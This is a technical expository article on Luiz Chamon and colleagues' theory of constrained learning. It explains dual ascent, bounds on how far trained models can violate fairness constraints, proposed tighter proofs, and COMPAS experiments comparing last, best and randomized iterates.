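# Luiz Chamon's work on near-optimal and feasible solutions of constrained learning problems

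## Training a model under constraints, and why it can stop at a model that breaks them

Constrained learning trains a model to do well on one main objective while keeping other measured losses, such as unfairness or sensitivity to tampered inputs, at or below set limits. Luiz Chamon, an assistant professor at the applied mathematics centre of École polytechnique in France, has developed a theory of it, largely with Alejandro Ribeiro of the University of Pennsylvania. The usual training method finds roughly the right value of the objective but can stop at a model that breaks the limits. *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* (Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro, 2024) bounds how badly such a model can break them.

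Chamon argues for constraints because a standard learner minimizes one average loss, which doesn't stop the model from behaving badly in ways the loss does not measure. "Learning is doing exactly what we asked for," as Chamon put it in the talk slides *learning under requirements* (2024). (The title slide is dated March 2024, but the slides cite a 2025 conference paper, so the talk was probably a year later.) In *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning* (2020), Chamon and Ribeiro trained a small neural network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Without constraints, the network changed its prediction for around 8% of the test cases when they reversed the recorded gender.

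The common remedy is to add a penalty to the training loss, equal to a measure of the unwanted behaviour, such as unfairness, multiplied by a fixed weight. Chamon objects that nobody knows what weight to pick. No simple relation connects the weight to how unfair the trained model will be, and a weight that works for one dataset or model may fail for the next. Classical learning theory does not help much either, because its guarantees for unseen data cover the sum of loss and penalty, and a model can do well on the sum while missing the requirement. With a constraint, the engineer sets the limit directly, in the units of the requirement. On his slides, Chamon calls a requirement "a constraint, not a cost". By the end of the talk, he had softened his claim for constrained learning from "the right tool" to "a good tool".

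### The problem, and a fairness example

Write f for a model and θ for its adjustable parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. The problem is to

minimize ℓ0(f) subject to ℓi(f) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, m,

where f ranges over all the models that some choice of θ can produce. Here ℓ0 is the average loss on the main task. Each of the other ℓi is an average loss minus its limit, or in other words the constraint's slack, which is positive when the model violates the constraint. A model is feasible when none of its slacks is positive.

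Elenter and colleagues use the COMPAS data, a set of criminal records published by the news organization ProPublica, to predict who will reoffend. The main loss is cross-entropy, which is small when the model gives high probability to what actually happened. The constraints limit how much the model's predictions change when one protected attribute, gender or race, is altered and everything else about the person stays the same. For example, "Male" might become "Female", or "Caucasian" might become "African-American". The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far apart the predicted distributions are before and after the change, and is zero when they agree. Each constraint requires the average divergence under one such alteration to be at most a small number c.

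A model that never sees gender or race meets all of these constraints exactly, because altering those attributes does not change its predictions. Chamon and Ribeiro acknowledged this in 2020 for the income example, adding that masking the attributes can cause other fairness problems. Elenter and colleagues motivate the constraints by noting that hiding gender and race from the model is not enough, since other features correlate with them. That is true of fairness more broadly, but it is a poor argument for these constraints. The COMPAS problem is better read as a test of the training method than as a case that requires constrained learning.

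This problem is a useful test because it is non-convex. In a convex problem, any blend of two feasible models is also feasible, and its loss is never higher than the weighted average of theirs. Cross-entropy and the divergence are convex in the model's outputs but not in a neural network's weights, because averaging the weights of two networks does not average their outputs. For example, two networks can compute the same function with their hidden units in different orders, but averaging their weights may produce a useless network.

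Non-convexity also rules out the fix of training as usual and then moving the result to the nearest feasible model. That projection is easy for a limit on the size of the weights, because one can shrink the weights until they meet it. There is no comparable method for the set of fair neural networks, because finding the nearest member of that set is itself a constrained non-convex problem, about as hard as the original one.

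### Dual ascent

The way round is to put a price on each constraint and let the prices adjust. Give constraint i a multiplier λi ≥ 0 and form the Lagrangian,

L(f, λ) = ℓ0(f) + λ1ℓ1(f) + … + λmℓm(f).

For fixed multipliers, the Lagrangian is a penalized training loss of the kind Chamon criticized. The dual function g(λ) is the smallest value of the Lagrangian over all models in the class. No value of g can exceed the best feasible objective value, because a feasible model has no positive slacks and its Lagrangian is therefore at most ℓ0(f). The largest value of g is thus the tightest lower bound this construction gives. The duality gap is the difference between the best feasible value and that bound.

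The dual function is easy to climb even when the original problem is a mess. For any one model, L is a straight line (or a flat plane) in λ, and g follows the lowest of these at each point, which makes it concave. A direction for the climb comes free with training, since the slacks of a model that minimizes the Lagrangian give a supergradient of g, the counterpart of a gradient for a concave function with kinks. Dual ascent starts with every multiplier at zero and repeats three steps:

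1. Train a model f that minimizes L(f, λ) for the current multipliers.
2. Measure the slack ℓi(f) of each constraint.
3. Update each multiplier by λi ← max(0, λi + η·ℓi(f)), where η is a fixed step size.

After each round of training, a constraint's weight, called its multiplier, increases if the model violates the constraint and decreases, though never below zero, if the model satisfies it with room to spare. Only the training step takes much computation, and it is ordinary unconstrained training. In practice, few people run it to completion each round. Chamon and Ribeiro updated the multipliers after each pass through the data and reported good results, but noted that their convergence theorem no longer applied.

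### What the earlier theorems had covered

Two earlier papers addressed whether constrained learning works when the learner has only samples. Chamon and Ribeiro argued in 2020 that learning with constraints is no harder than learning without them in terms of the number of samples needed. They also showed that, for convex losses, dual ascent reaches a value of the Lagrangian close to the best value of the constrained problem. The gap between these values shrinks with more data and a richer class of models, and grows when the constraints are hard to meet.

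In *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses*, Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2021) extended the result on values to non-convex losses, under extra conditions on the data and the model class. They also found that the 2020 claim about sample sizes was too broad. In their counterexample, the constraints hold with no margin, so sampling noise rules out the better of two candidate models. A learner that imposes the constraints directly on the sample therefore picks the wrong model with probability one, however many samples it has.

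Neither paper showed that the final model is feasible. The closest result is a theorem in the 2021 paper, where Chamon and colleagues proved that, at the optimal multipliers, at least one Lagrangian minimizer approximately meets the constraints. There may be several minimizers, though, and training may find a different one. They wrote that their theorem on the algorithm itself covers the value and does not establish that the final model is near-optimal or even approximately feasible. Optimization researchers call this the problem of primal recovery, and it remains in newer work. The convergence theorem in *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* (2025) covers the multipliers but also leaves open whether the trained model is feasible.

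### A small problem that never settles

A small example shows what goes wrong. Let each model be a single constant φ, with main loss ℓ0 = ½(1 − φ)² and one constraint, ℓ1 = φ − ½ ≤ 0. The loss is smallest at φ = 1, but the constraint requires φ to be at most ½. Suppose the class contains only φ = 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The gaps between these values make the problem non-convex and stand for the functions that a real network cannot represent. The best feasible model is φ = 0.4, with loss ½ × 0.6² = 0.18.

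For a given λ, completing the square shows that the allowed φ nearest to 1 − λ minimizes the Lagrangian. With step size η = 0.3, dual ascent runs as follows.

| Step | λ | Chosen φ | Slack | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.5 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.8 | +0.3 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.8 | +0.3 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.6 | +0.1 | 0.36 |
| 5–8 | 0.36 to 0.45 | 0.6 | +0.1 | up 0.03 a step, to 0.48 |
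| 9 | 0.48 | 0.6 | +0.1 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.48 |
| 11 | 0.48 | 0.6 | +0.1 | 0.51 |

From step 9 on, the run alternates between φ = 0.6, which violates the constraint by 0.1, and φ = 0.4, which is feasible. Whether training ends on a feasible model depends on whether the last step is odd or even.

The multiplier behaves as it should, staying between 0.48 and 0.51, close to the dual function's maximum at λ = 0.5. At that maximum, the two models have the same Lagrangian value: φ = 0.6 gives 0.08 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.13, and φ = 0.4 gives 0.18 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.13. The dual optimum is therefore 0.13, and the duality gap is 0.05. The 2021 theorem suggests that at least one minimizer should be feasible, and here only φ = 0.4 is. A smaller step size would bring λ closer to 0.5, but training would still alternate between the two models because no model in the class has a slack of exactly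 zero.

The same thing happens with real networks. Elenter and colleagues tracked the constraints in a fairness problem over the later part of training, after accuracy had settled at around the halfway point. At least one constraint was violated in 85% of the iterations shown. (Their conference poster gives 82%, without an explanation for the difference.) Each constraint but one was violated in 30–45% of the iterations, and the total is much higher because the constraints are not all violated at the same time. Someone who stopped at an arbitrary point in that stretch would have had roughly a one in seven chance of getting a feasible model. These figures count a model that slightly exceeds a limit the same as one that far exceeds it.

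### Why the guarantees fall back on randomization

What dual ascent does control is the average. Each update raises a multiplier by at least η times the slack, since taking the maximum with zero can only push the result up. Adding up T updates from a start at zero, the total slack is at most the final multiplier divided by η, and the average slack is at most

λi / (ηT).

If some model meets every constraint with room to spare, the multipliers stay bounded, and this limit on the average violation shrinks towards zero as training goes on. The argument does not require convexity. In the example, the average slack over the first 100 steps is 0.48 / (0.3 × 100) = 0.016, even though the slack at every step is at least 0.1 away from zero.

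In a convex problem, one can go from an average of slacks to a single model by averaging the iterates, because the slack of the averaged model is at most the average of the slacks. Averaging 0.4 and 0.6 gives φ = 0.5, which meets the constraint exactly at a loss of 0.125, but 0.5 is not in the class. Neural networks have a similar problem, because averaging their weights gives a network with no particular relation to the originals, and averaging their outputs generally gives a function that no single network in the class computes.

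Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias write in *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* (2026) that, without convexity, dual information determines only an average of the constraint values of several near-minimizers, not the values of any single predictor the learner could return. This happens in the example at λ = 0.5, where the supergradients of g fill the interval from −0.1 to 0.1. Because the interval contains zero, this λ is optimal, but only a mixture of the two models has zero slack. The models therefore may not converge even when the multipliers do. *AL-CoLe* (2025) aims to fix this by changing the Lagrangian.

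Using the mixture itself provides a guarantee without convexity. A randomized predictor stores the iterates and draws one of them at random for each prediction. Chamon and colleagues proved that such a predictor meets each constraint on average, up to sampling error and a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/(ηT), and that its expected main loss is near-optimal. Earlier work on fair classification had returned randomized classifiers for the same reason. In the example, an equal mix of φ = 0.4 and φ = 0.6 has an average slack of zero and an average loss of (0.18 + 0.08)/2 = 0.13. This loss matches the dual optimum and is lower than the 0.18 of the best feasible single model, but half of the mixture's predictions come from a model that breaks the constraint.

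Storing every iterate is also impractical for large networks, and many applications have kept only the last or the best model from the run. This has often worked well, though without a theorem to justify it. Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro set out to explain why it works.

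## How far the trained model can be from meeting the constraints

In the constants example, the problem came from the gaps between the allowed values. If training could pick any constant between 0 and 1, the Lagrangian would have a single minimizer, φ = 1 − λ, for each multiplier λ. At λ = ½ this gives φ = ½, which meets the constraint exactly. A class with very small gaps should do almost as well, and Elenter and colleagues prove a version of this for models in general.

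### The convex problem behind the training problem

Because the losses are convex in a model's outputs, one can take a convex set F of functions that contains every model in the class and pose the same problem over F:

minimize ℓ0(φ) subject to ℓi(φ) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, m, where φ ranges over F.

This is the functional problem, and training solves a restricted version of it. The smallest possible F is the closed convex hull of the class, which consists of all weighted averages of its models and the limits of those averages. F can also be larger, such as a suitable set of continuous functions, as long as it is compact. In the constants example, F is the interval from 0 to 1.

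The functional problem is a useful reference point, though nobody solves it in practice. If the main loss is strongly convex, the problem's Lagrangian has exactly one minimizer over F for each λ, written φ(λ). Let G be the dual function of the functional problem, as distinct from g, the dual function of the model class. Because the minimizer is unique, G is differentiable, and its gradient at λ is the list of slacks of φ(λ). At the maximum of G, no component of the gradient can be positive, because raising that multiplier would then increase G. The minimizer at that point therefore has no positive slack, so it is feasible, and it solves the functional problem.

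None of this applies to g. In the example, G(λ) = λ/2 − λ²/2 is a smooth parabola that peaks at λ = ½, where g has a kink. Rahimi and colleagues add that, without convexity, the Lagrangian may have no minimizer.

Below, φ° is the solution of the functional problem and λ° are its optimal multipliers. For the model class, λ⋆ are the multipliers that maximize g, and f⋆ is any model that minimizes the Lagrangian at λ⋆. Dual ascent is used to find λ⋆ and f⋆.

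### What the theorem assumes

The distance ‖φ − φ′‖ is the root-mean-square difference between the outputs of two functions over the data. The last column gives the values for the constants example.

| Assumption | In symbols | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Every loss is convex in φ and changes by at most M per unit of distance | ℓi(φ) − ℓi(φ′) ≤ M‖φ − φ′‖ | M = 1 |
| The main loss is strongly convex | ℓ0(φ′) ≥ ℓ0(φ) + ⟨∇ℓ0(φ), φ′ − φ⟩ + (μ0/2)‖φ′ − φ‖² | μ0 = 1 |
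| Every loss is smooth | ‖∇ℓi(φ) − ∇ℓi(φ′)‖ ≤ β‖φ − φ′‖ | β = 1 |
| Some function in F is strictly feasible, and has lower slacks than f⋆ and φ(λ⋆) | ℓi(φ) < min{0, ℓi(f⋆), ℓi(φ(λ⋆))} for every i | φ = 0, slack −0.5 |
| Every function in F has a model within the richness error ν | ‖φ − f‖ ≤ ν for some model f | ν = 0.1 |
| The gradients of the constraints at φ° are linearly independent | ‖a1∇ℓ1(φ°) + … + am∇ℓm(φ°)‖ ≥ σ whenever a has length 1 | σ = 1 |

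The convexity assumption applies to the function φ, not the weights, but it still excludes recall, false positive rates and fairness measures such as equalized odds. Rahimi and colleagues point out that these are not convex in the predictor, whatever the model. Elenter and colleagues single out the last assumption as the awkward one, since practitioners can choose the losses but cannot directly control σ. *AL-CoLe* relies on a similar condition on gradients and calls it "less transparent" because it depends on what happens at the optimum.

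### The proof

Both halves of the proof use one estimate. For any λ, some model lies within ν of φ(λ), and replacing φ(λ) by that model changes each loss by at most Mν. Hence

0 ≤ g(λ) − G(λ) ≤ Mν(1 + ‖λ‖₁),

where ‖λ‖₁ is the sum of the multipliers. Call the right-hand side E when λ = λ⋆.

The next step is to pass from f⋆ to φ° by way of φ(λ⋆), the functional minimizer at the multipliers that training finds:

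ℓ(f⋆) − ℓ(φ°) = [ℓ(f⋆) − ℓ(φ(λ⋆))] + [ℓ(φ(λ⋆)) − ℓ(φ°)].

Here ℓ is the list of all m slacks. The first bracket is the effect of restricting the model class while the multipliers stay fixed. The second is the effect of changing the multipliers from λ° to λ⋆ in the functional problem.

Start with the multipliers. Because λ⋆ maximizes g, and g is never below G,

G(λ°) ≤ g(λ°) ≤ g(λ⋆) ≤ G(λ⋆) + E.

So G(λ⋆) is within E of the maximum of G, which is attained at λ°. If G curves downwards at a rate of at least μG between λ⋆ and λ°, then ‖λ⋆ − λ°‖² ≤ 2E/μG. The slacks are the gradient of G, so if that gradient changes at a rate of at most βG, the second bracket has length at most βG√(2E/μG).

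For the restricted class F, Elenter and colleagues use the perturbation function P(ε), the lowest main loss over F when the constraints become ℓi(φ) + εi ≤ 0. A positive εi tightens constraint i. The convex conjugate of P, which is the largest value of λ·ε − P(ε) over all ε, equals −G(λ). Conjugation turns an upper limit on curvature into a lower limit, so P curves upwards at a rate of at least 1/βG.

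Now take ε = −ℓ(φ(λ⋆)) and ε′ = −ℓ(f⋆), the perturbations at which each function just meets the constraints. The multipliers λ⋆ are a slope of P at ε, and therefore

P(ε′) ≥ P(ε) + λ⋆·(ε′ − ε) + ‖ε′ − ε‖²/(2βG).

There is also an upper limit on P(ε′). Since f⋆ is feasible for the problem perturbed by ε′, P(ε′) is at most ℓ0(f⋆), which equals g(λ⋆) + λ⋆·ε′. Weak duality gives P(ε) ≥ G(λ⋆) + λ⋆·ε. Subtracting,

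P(ε′) − P(ε) ≤ E + λ⋆·(ε′ − ε).

The terms in λ⋆ cancel between the two inequalities, which leaves ‖ε′ − ε‖² ≤ 2βG·E. Adding the two brackets gives the paper's Proposition 3.1:

‖ℓ(f⋆) − ℓ(φ°)‖ ≤ √(2βG·E) · (1 + √(βG/μG)).

What remains is to express the curvature of G in terms of the losses. If the constraint gradients are independent, a change in the multipliers has to move φ(λ), and strong convexity of the main loss turns that movement into curvature. With Δ the larger of ‖λ⋆‖₁ and ‖λ°‖₁, Lemma 3.1 gives

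μG = μ0σ² / (β²(1 + Δ)²) and βG = √m·M²/μ0.

### The theorem

Theorem 3.1 puts these together. For every Lagrangian minimizer f⋆ at the optimal multipliers, each slack of f⋆ differs from the corresponding slack of φ° by at most

Γ2 = M · [1 + (M/σ)(β/μ0)(1 + Δ)] · √(2mMν(1 + ‖λ⋆‖₁)/μ0).

If V is the best feasible value of the main loss within the class, then

|V − ℓ0(f⋆)| ≤ (1 + ‖λ⋆‖₁)Mν + Γ1 + ‖λ⋆‖₁Γ2.

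Here Γ1 = Mν(1 + ‖λ̃‖₁) is an earlier bound on the duality gap, and λ̃ is the vector of optimal multipliers for the problem with every limit tightened by Mν.

The bound covers every minimizer, which is the main advance over the 2021 theorem. That theorem covered at least one minimizer, but not necessarily the one that training finds. In the example, the new bound covers both φ = 0.4 and φ = 0.6.

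Since φ° has no positive slack, the bound means that f⋆ cannot violate any constraint by more than Γ2. It also means that f⋆ cannot satisfy the constraints by a much wider margin than φ° does. If φ° meets a constraint with more than Γ2 to spare, f⋆ must meet it too.

The results above assume exact minimizers at exactly optimal multipliers, with losses averaged over the whole population. A separate result extends them to the best iterate of a real run. Γ2 depends on ν and not on the sample size, so more data would not shrink it. *AL-CoLe* points out the same limitation for the main loss, where the earlier guarantees include a constant error that remains however large the sample is.

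There is a slip in how the bound depends on m. In deriving βG, the appendix uses √m·M as the Lipschitz constant of the list of slacks in one line and M in the next. Each slack separately has constant M, so √m·M is right in both places, and βG should be mM²/μ0. The corrected Γ2 has an extra √m on the condition-number term:

M · [1 + √m·(M/σ)(β/μ0)(1 + Δ)] · √(2mMν(1 + ‖λ⋆‖₁)/μ0).

The correction doesn't change how the bound depends on ν. Elenter and colleagues' poster lists seven constraints for COMPAS (one for gender and six for pairs of racial groups), and with that many the correction multiplies the bound by at most about 2.6.

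### What the bound gives in the constants example

With M = μ0 = β = σ = m = 1 and both optimal multipliers equal to ½, the bound becomes Γ2 = 2.5·√(3ν). At ν = 0.1 it is 1.37, while the true violation is at most 0.1. No constant between 0 and 1 can violate the constraint by more than 0.5, so the theorem gives no information here. The bound on the main loss is 0.98, which is also uninformative because that loss never exceeds 0.5.

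A finer grid helps only a little. If the class is 0.01, 0.03, …, 0.99, then ν = 0.01 and the minimizers at λ = ½ are 0.49 and 0.51. The true violation is at most 0.01, but the bound is 0.43. The theorem guarantees a violation of at most 0.01 only if ν is about 5 × 10⁻⁶ or less, which takes a grid of roughly 94,000 constants, although these 50 are enough.

Most of the looseness in the bound comes from E. At ν = 0.1 the proof allows for g(½) − G(½) to be as large as 0.15, but the actual difference is 0.13 − 0.125 = 0.005. Because of the square root, this inflates the bound by a factor of about 5.5. The remaining factor of 2.5 comes from allowing for changed multipliers, although they do not change in this example.

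The theorem explains why a richer class brings every Lagrangian minimizer closer to a feasible function, and why tight limits, which tend to raise the multipliers, make this harder. The benefit of a richer class was not obvious, because one expects a bigger network to fit better but not to make dual ascent more reliable at finding a feasible model. The theorem cannot certify that a given trained model is close to feasible, because the bound is loose and depends on ν, σ and λ°, which an engineer with a trained network does not know.

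### Do the assumptions hold on COMPAS?

Elenter and colleagues do not check their assumptions against the COMPAS problem, so the following check is not theirs. Two of the assumptions are well supported. The fairness constraints are convex in the predictor, and a predictor that ignores gender and race is strictly feasible, with lower slacks than any model whose predictions respond to every alteration.

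The Lipschitz constant is a problem for cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability given to the true outcome, because the slope −1/p is unbounded as p approaches 0. Restricting F to predictors whose probabilities stay between 0.01 and 0.99 makes M about 100, but the curvature 1/p² then ranges from about 1 to 10,000, so β/μ0 is about 10,000. Even with σ = 1, seven constraints and all multipliers set to zero, Γ2 is then about 4 × 10⁹·√ν. Elenter and colleagues set the fairness limit at c = 0.001, and certifying a violation no larger than that would require a ν of around 10⁻²⁵. Treating the network's raw scores as the function, before their conversion into probabilities, would bound the slope, but the divergence would no longer be convex.

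σ also cannot be near 1 when the limit is tight. For small differences, the divergence grows with the square of the gap between the two predictions, while its gradient grows only in proportion to the gap. With predictions near ½, a divergence of 0.001 corresponds to a gap of about two percentage points. The gradient therefore shrinks like √c, so a limit a hundred times tighter makes it ten times smaller. A constraint that φ° meets with zero divergence has zero gradient, which makes σ zero and the bound infinite. The six race constraints are a further concern because they compare only four groups, which have only three independent differences between them. If race shifted everyone's prediction by the same amount and the groups did not differ in other features, the six gradients would be nearly dependent.

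The multipliers also tend to grow as c falls. At the solution, the constraint gradients, weighted by their multipliers, must balance the gradient of the main loss, so smaller constraint gradients require larger multipliers. Both effects increase Γ2.

A less visible difficulty is that the constraints depend on predictions for people whose recorded gender or race has been switched, and some of these altered records may be rare or missing in the data. The main loss does not depend on predictions for missing records, so it cannot be strongly convex in any norm that includes them. Boero, Nixon and Ribeiro (2026) address this in a footnote to a related theorem in *Learning Samples Importance* by requiring strong convexity in a norm that controls the constraint losses. On COMPAS, this means every kind of altered record must be reasonably common among the real ones.

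### A shorter proof without σ

The problem with σ comes from the 2024 proof. Boero and colleagues study constraints that must hold at almost every data point instead of on average, and they split the error in the same way, but their bound contains neither σ nor β. To bound the error from the changed multipliers, they use a property called co-coercivity, which implies that where a smooth concave function is close to its maximum value, its gradient is also close to its gradient at the maximum. This removes the need for a lower limit on curvature, which was the only source of σ. To bound the error from the restricted class, they use the strong convexity of the Lagrangian instead of the perturbation function.

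For average constraints, strong convexity is enough for both halves. At λ⋆ the Lagrangian over F has its minimum at φ(λ⋆), and any function whose Lagrangian value is within E of that minimum lies within √(2E/μ0) of φ(λ⋆). The trained model f⋆ qualifies by the first estimate of the proof. So does φ°, because it is feasible and its Lagrangian value is therefore at most ℓ0(φ°) = G(λ°) ≤ G(λ⋆) + E. The two functions are thus at most 2√(2E/μ0) apart, and each slack differs by at most

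2M·√(2Mν(1 + ‖λ⋆‖₁)/μ0).

The bound also no longer depends on the number of constraints. A small σ on COMPAS therefore does not indicate that the trained model will violate its constraints by a large amount. Large multipliers still loosen the bound, but they appear in it only under a square root.

The assumptions of the 2024 paper allow a further step, which neither paper takes. The estimate E charges Mν for moving a distance ν away from φ(λ⋆), as if the Lagrangian sloped there. Yet the proof of Lemma 3.1 already takes the gradient of the Lagrangian to be zero at its minimizer. If it is, smoothness limits the rise to ½β(1 + ‖λ⋆‖₁)ν², and using this in place of E gives

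2Mν·√(β(1 + ‖λ⋆‖₁)/μ0).

This bound shrinks in proportion to ν instead of √ν, which makes a large difference in the constants example:

| | ν = 0.1 | ν = 0.01 | ν needed to certify 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Γ2 from Theorem 3.1 | 1.37 | 0.43 | 0.000005 |
| Bound without σ | 1.10 | 0.35 | 0.000008 |
| Bound with zero gradient at φ(λ⋆) | 0.24 | 0.024 | 0.004 |
| Largest true violation | 0.1 | 0.01 | – |

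The zero-gradient condition can fail when φ(λ⋆) lies on the edge of F and the Lagrangian would keep falling beyond it, which leaves only the √ν bound. With the COMPAS constants above and all multipliers set to zero, the sharper bound would guarantee a violation of at most 0.001 once ν is below 5 × 10⁻⁸. That requirement is much less strict than 10⁻²⁵, but there is no practical way to measure ν for the 64-unit network that Elenter and colleagues trained.

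## Choosing which trained model to keep, and checking it

Dual ascent produces a sequence of models, and the engineer has to choose which to use. Keeping the last iterate is easiest, but neither the theorem on Lagrangian minimizers nor its extension to real runs covers it. Keeping the best iterate requires storing one extra copy of the model, and it has a bound. A randomized predictor has a guarantee that doesn't require a rich model class, but it is awkward to store and use.

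### What a randomized predictor costs

A run of 400 steps produces 400 networks, but storing them all is unnecessary. Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, proved that a mixture of at most m + 1 of the iterates does at least as well as the mixture of all T of them. They measure the loss and slacks of every iterate and then choose probabilities p1, …, pT to

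minimize Σt pt·ℓ0(ft) subject to Σt pt·ℓi(ft) ≤ ε for every i,

where ε is the average violation they are willing to accept. This is a linear program, so some corner of the allowed region is optimal. At a corner, at least T of the program's conditions hold with equality. The requirement that the probabilities sum to one is one of these, and the slacks supply at most m more, so at least T − m − 1 of the probabilities must be zero. For the seven COMPAS constraints, eight networks are enough. In the constants example with ε = 0, the program picks φ = 0.4 and φ = 0.6 with probability ½ each.

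*Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (2018) recommends evaluating only a subsample of the candidate models, but the candidates still take up storage until training ends. Boosted decision trees avoid this problem because each round of boosting adds to the existing model, so the last model contains all the earlier ones. *FairGBM* (2022) uses this to get a randomized classifier with no extra memory.

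The randomness itself is a bigger problem. In *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic*, Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta (2019) describe a randomized spam filter that catches a certain email 99% of the time, so a spammer who sends hundreds of copies can expect some to get through. They add that such classifiers are hard to debug and test, and that the same person may get different outcomes if classified twice. Such different outcomes are hard to defend in a model that predicts reoffending, especially when its constraints are meant to make it fair. Elenter and colleagues also object that randomization makes decisions harder to explain.

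### The bound for the best iterate

To cover a real run, Elenter and colleagues let each training step return a model whose Lagrangian value is up to ρ above the minimum. They also let the multiplier updates use noisy slacks, such as estimates from a batch of data, as long as these are right on average. Let D be the largest value of the dual function g, and let S² be an upper limit on the expected sum of the squared measured slacks. Lemma 4.1 states that, with probability one, the highest dual function value seen so far comes in the limit to within

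ηS²/2 + ρ

of D. The proof follows the squared distance between the current multipliers and an optimal λ⋆. One update changes this distance, on average, by at most

η²S² − 2η(D − g(λ) − ρ).

The first term accounts for noise and overshooting, and the second is the progress. As long as g(λ) is more than ηS²/2 + ρ below D, the second term is larger than the first and the distance shrinks on average. A distance cannot keep shrinking by a fixed amount, so g(λ) must eventually come within that margin of D.

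In the constants example, the slacks are ±0.1 once the run has settled, so S² = 0.01 and the lemma bounds the shortfall by 0.3 × 0.01/2 = 0.0015. The actual shortfall is 0.001.

Proposition 4.1 turns this into a bound on feasibility. If f is the model at the best multipliers,

‖ℓ(f) − ℓ(φ°)‖ ≤ √(2βG·(E + ηS²/2 + ρ)) · (1 + √(βG/μG)),

with E and μG now computed at those multipliers. This is the earlier bound with ηS²/2 + ρ added to E. The proof takes f to be an exact minimizer, which the training step may not have found. The bound survives this, because an inexact f adds only ρ to a term that the final formula has already enlarged by ηS²/2 + ρ.

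The argument that avoided σ extends in the same way, and bounds the difference in each slack by

2M·√(2(E + ηS²/2 + ρ)/μ0).

Even with a perfect model class and exact minimization, the bound is still 2MS·√(η/μ0). S is at least as large as the typical slack during the run, so the bound can improve on the slacks the engineer has already seen only if η is below μ0/(4M²). Elenter and colleagues used η = 2 on COMPAS. With M = μ0 = 1, the remaining term would be 2.8 times S.

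### Finding the best iterate

If each training step finds the exact minimum, the new model's Lagrangian value L(f, λ) equals the dual function value. The engineer can log this value at every step, before updating the multipliers, and save the model whenever the value reaches a new high. With inexact minimization, the logged value can be up to ρ too high, so picking the highest may add another ρ to the error.

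Early in training, ρ is large and the rule can pick a very poor model. A network that gives everyone a probability of ½ has a cross-entropy of about 0.69 and meets every fairness constraint. Training lowers the loss from there, so the highest value in the log may belong to the untrained network. Starting the log once the loss has settled is safer, as is freezing the multipliers at a promising step and training to convergence. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) uses the second method to get a single classifier, though that classifier may mildly violate the constraints.

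Even with exact minimization, the best iterate can be infeasible. Two runs of the constants example show this:

| Starting λ | Multipliers after settling | Dual function values | Best iterate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 and 0.51 | 0.128 and 0.129 | φ = 0.4, feasible |
| 0.01 | 0.49 and 0.52 | 0.129 and 0.128 | φ = 0.6, violates by 0.1 |

A change of 0.01 in the starting multiplier determines whether the model is feasible. The dual function value shows how good the multipliers are, but near λ = ½ both models minimize the Lagrangian almost equally well. A more sensible rule is to keep the feasible iterate with the lowest main loss among those with nearly the highest Lagrangian value. This picks φ = 0.4 in both runs. With several constraints there may be no such iterate, because each iterate can violate a different constraint.

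The log can also be used to check the last iterate. Proposition 4.1 relies only on the dual function value being close to D, so if the last iterate's value is d below the best, the same bound holds with d added to ηS²/2 + ρ. In both runs above, d is at most 0.001.

### The COMPAS experiment

Elenter and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 64 sigmoid units on COMPAS, limiting each average divergence to 0.001. They ran 400 iterations of Adam, a variant of gradient descent, with batches of 256 people and learning rates of 0.1 for the network and 2 for the multipliers. They compared the last iterate with a randomized predictor and with a network trained without constraints.

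The unconstrained network was slightly more accurate but more sensitive to changes in gender and race. The last iterate and the randomized predictor were similar in accuracy and fairness. The results are bar charts without numerical values, but the accuracy axis on Elenter and colleagues' poster runs only from 65% to 70%, so the constraints reduced accuracy by a few percentage points at most.

A numerical comparison by Cotter and colleagues shows that matching the randomized predictor does not make the last iterate feasible. They also used COMPAS, with a network of 10 hidden units and four constraints. For each of two racial groups and two genders, the share of actual reoffenders that the model flags could exceed the overall share by at most five percentage points. To choose the "best" iterate, they rank the iterates by training loss and by largest violation and keep the one whose worse rank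 is lowest, rather than the one with the highest dual function value. The table gives the results for the simpler of the two training methods they recommend, with slacks in percentage points.

| Model kept | Test error | Largest slack, training data | Largest slack, test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 31.1% | 11.5 | 10.8 |
| Last iterate | 31.3% | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Best-ranked iterate | 31.0% | −0.7 | −0.9 |
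| Mixture of all iterates | 30.9% | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Mixture of at most five iterates | 31.5% | 0.0 | 1.5 |

The last iterate does about as well as the mixture of all iterates, but both violate a constraint by about three points. Cotter and colleagues suspect that poor early iterates make the full mixture worse, which would make it easy to match. On test data, they found the last iterate worse than the best-ranked one on four of their seven datasets and similar on the other three. This is a good reason for someone who wants a single model to choose among the iterates instead of keeping the last one.

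Elenter and colleagues also tested whether a richer model class reduces violations. They used a fixed random linear map to compress the input data to between 2 and 23 features. As the number of features grew, the largest violation fell by up to a factor of ten.

This agrees with the theorem, but it doesn't isolate the effect of ν. Compressing the data raises ν by restricting the functions that the network can compute, but it also removes information and mixes gender and race into every remaining feature. Changing gender and race can move a person's data in four independent directions (one for gender and three for the four racial groups). With four or fewer compressed features, these directions generally fill the whole space, so a smooth model can hardly ignore them without giving everyone much the same prediction. Some of the improvement may come from having enough features to avoid this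 problem. Varying the number of hidden units without changing the data would be a better test.

The small violations are compatible with the earlier finding that at least one constraint was violated in 85% of iterations. Dual ascent pushes the slack of a binding constraint towards zero, and a slack that swings around zero is positive (violating the constraint) much of the time, even if the swings are small. In the constants example, a finer grid makes the violations smaller but does not make them less frequent. On COMPAS, exceeding the limit by 0.001 raises the typical change in a prediction near ½ from about 2 percentage points to about 3, and exceeding it by 0.01 raises the change to about 7.

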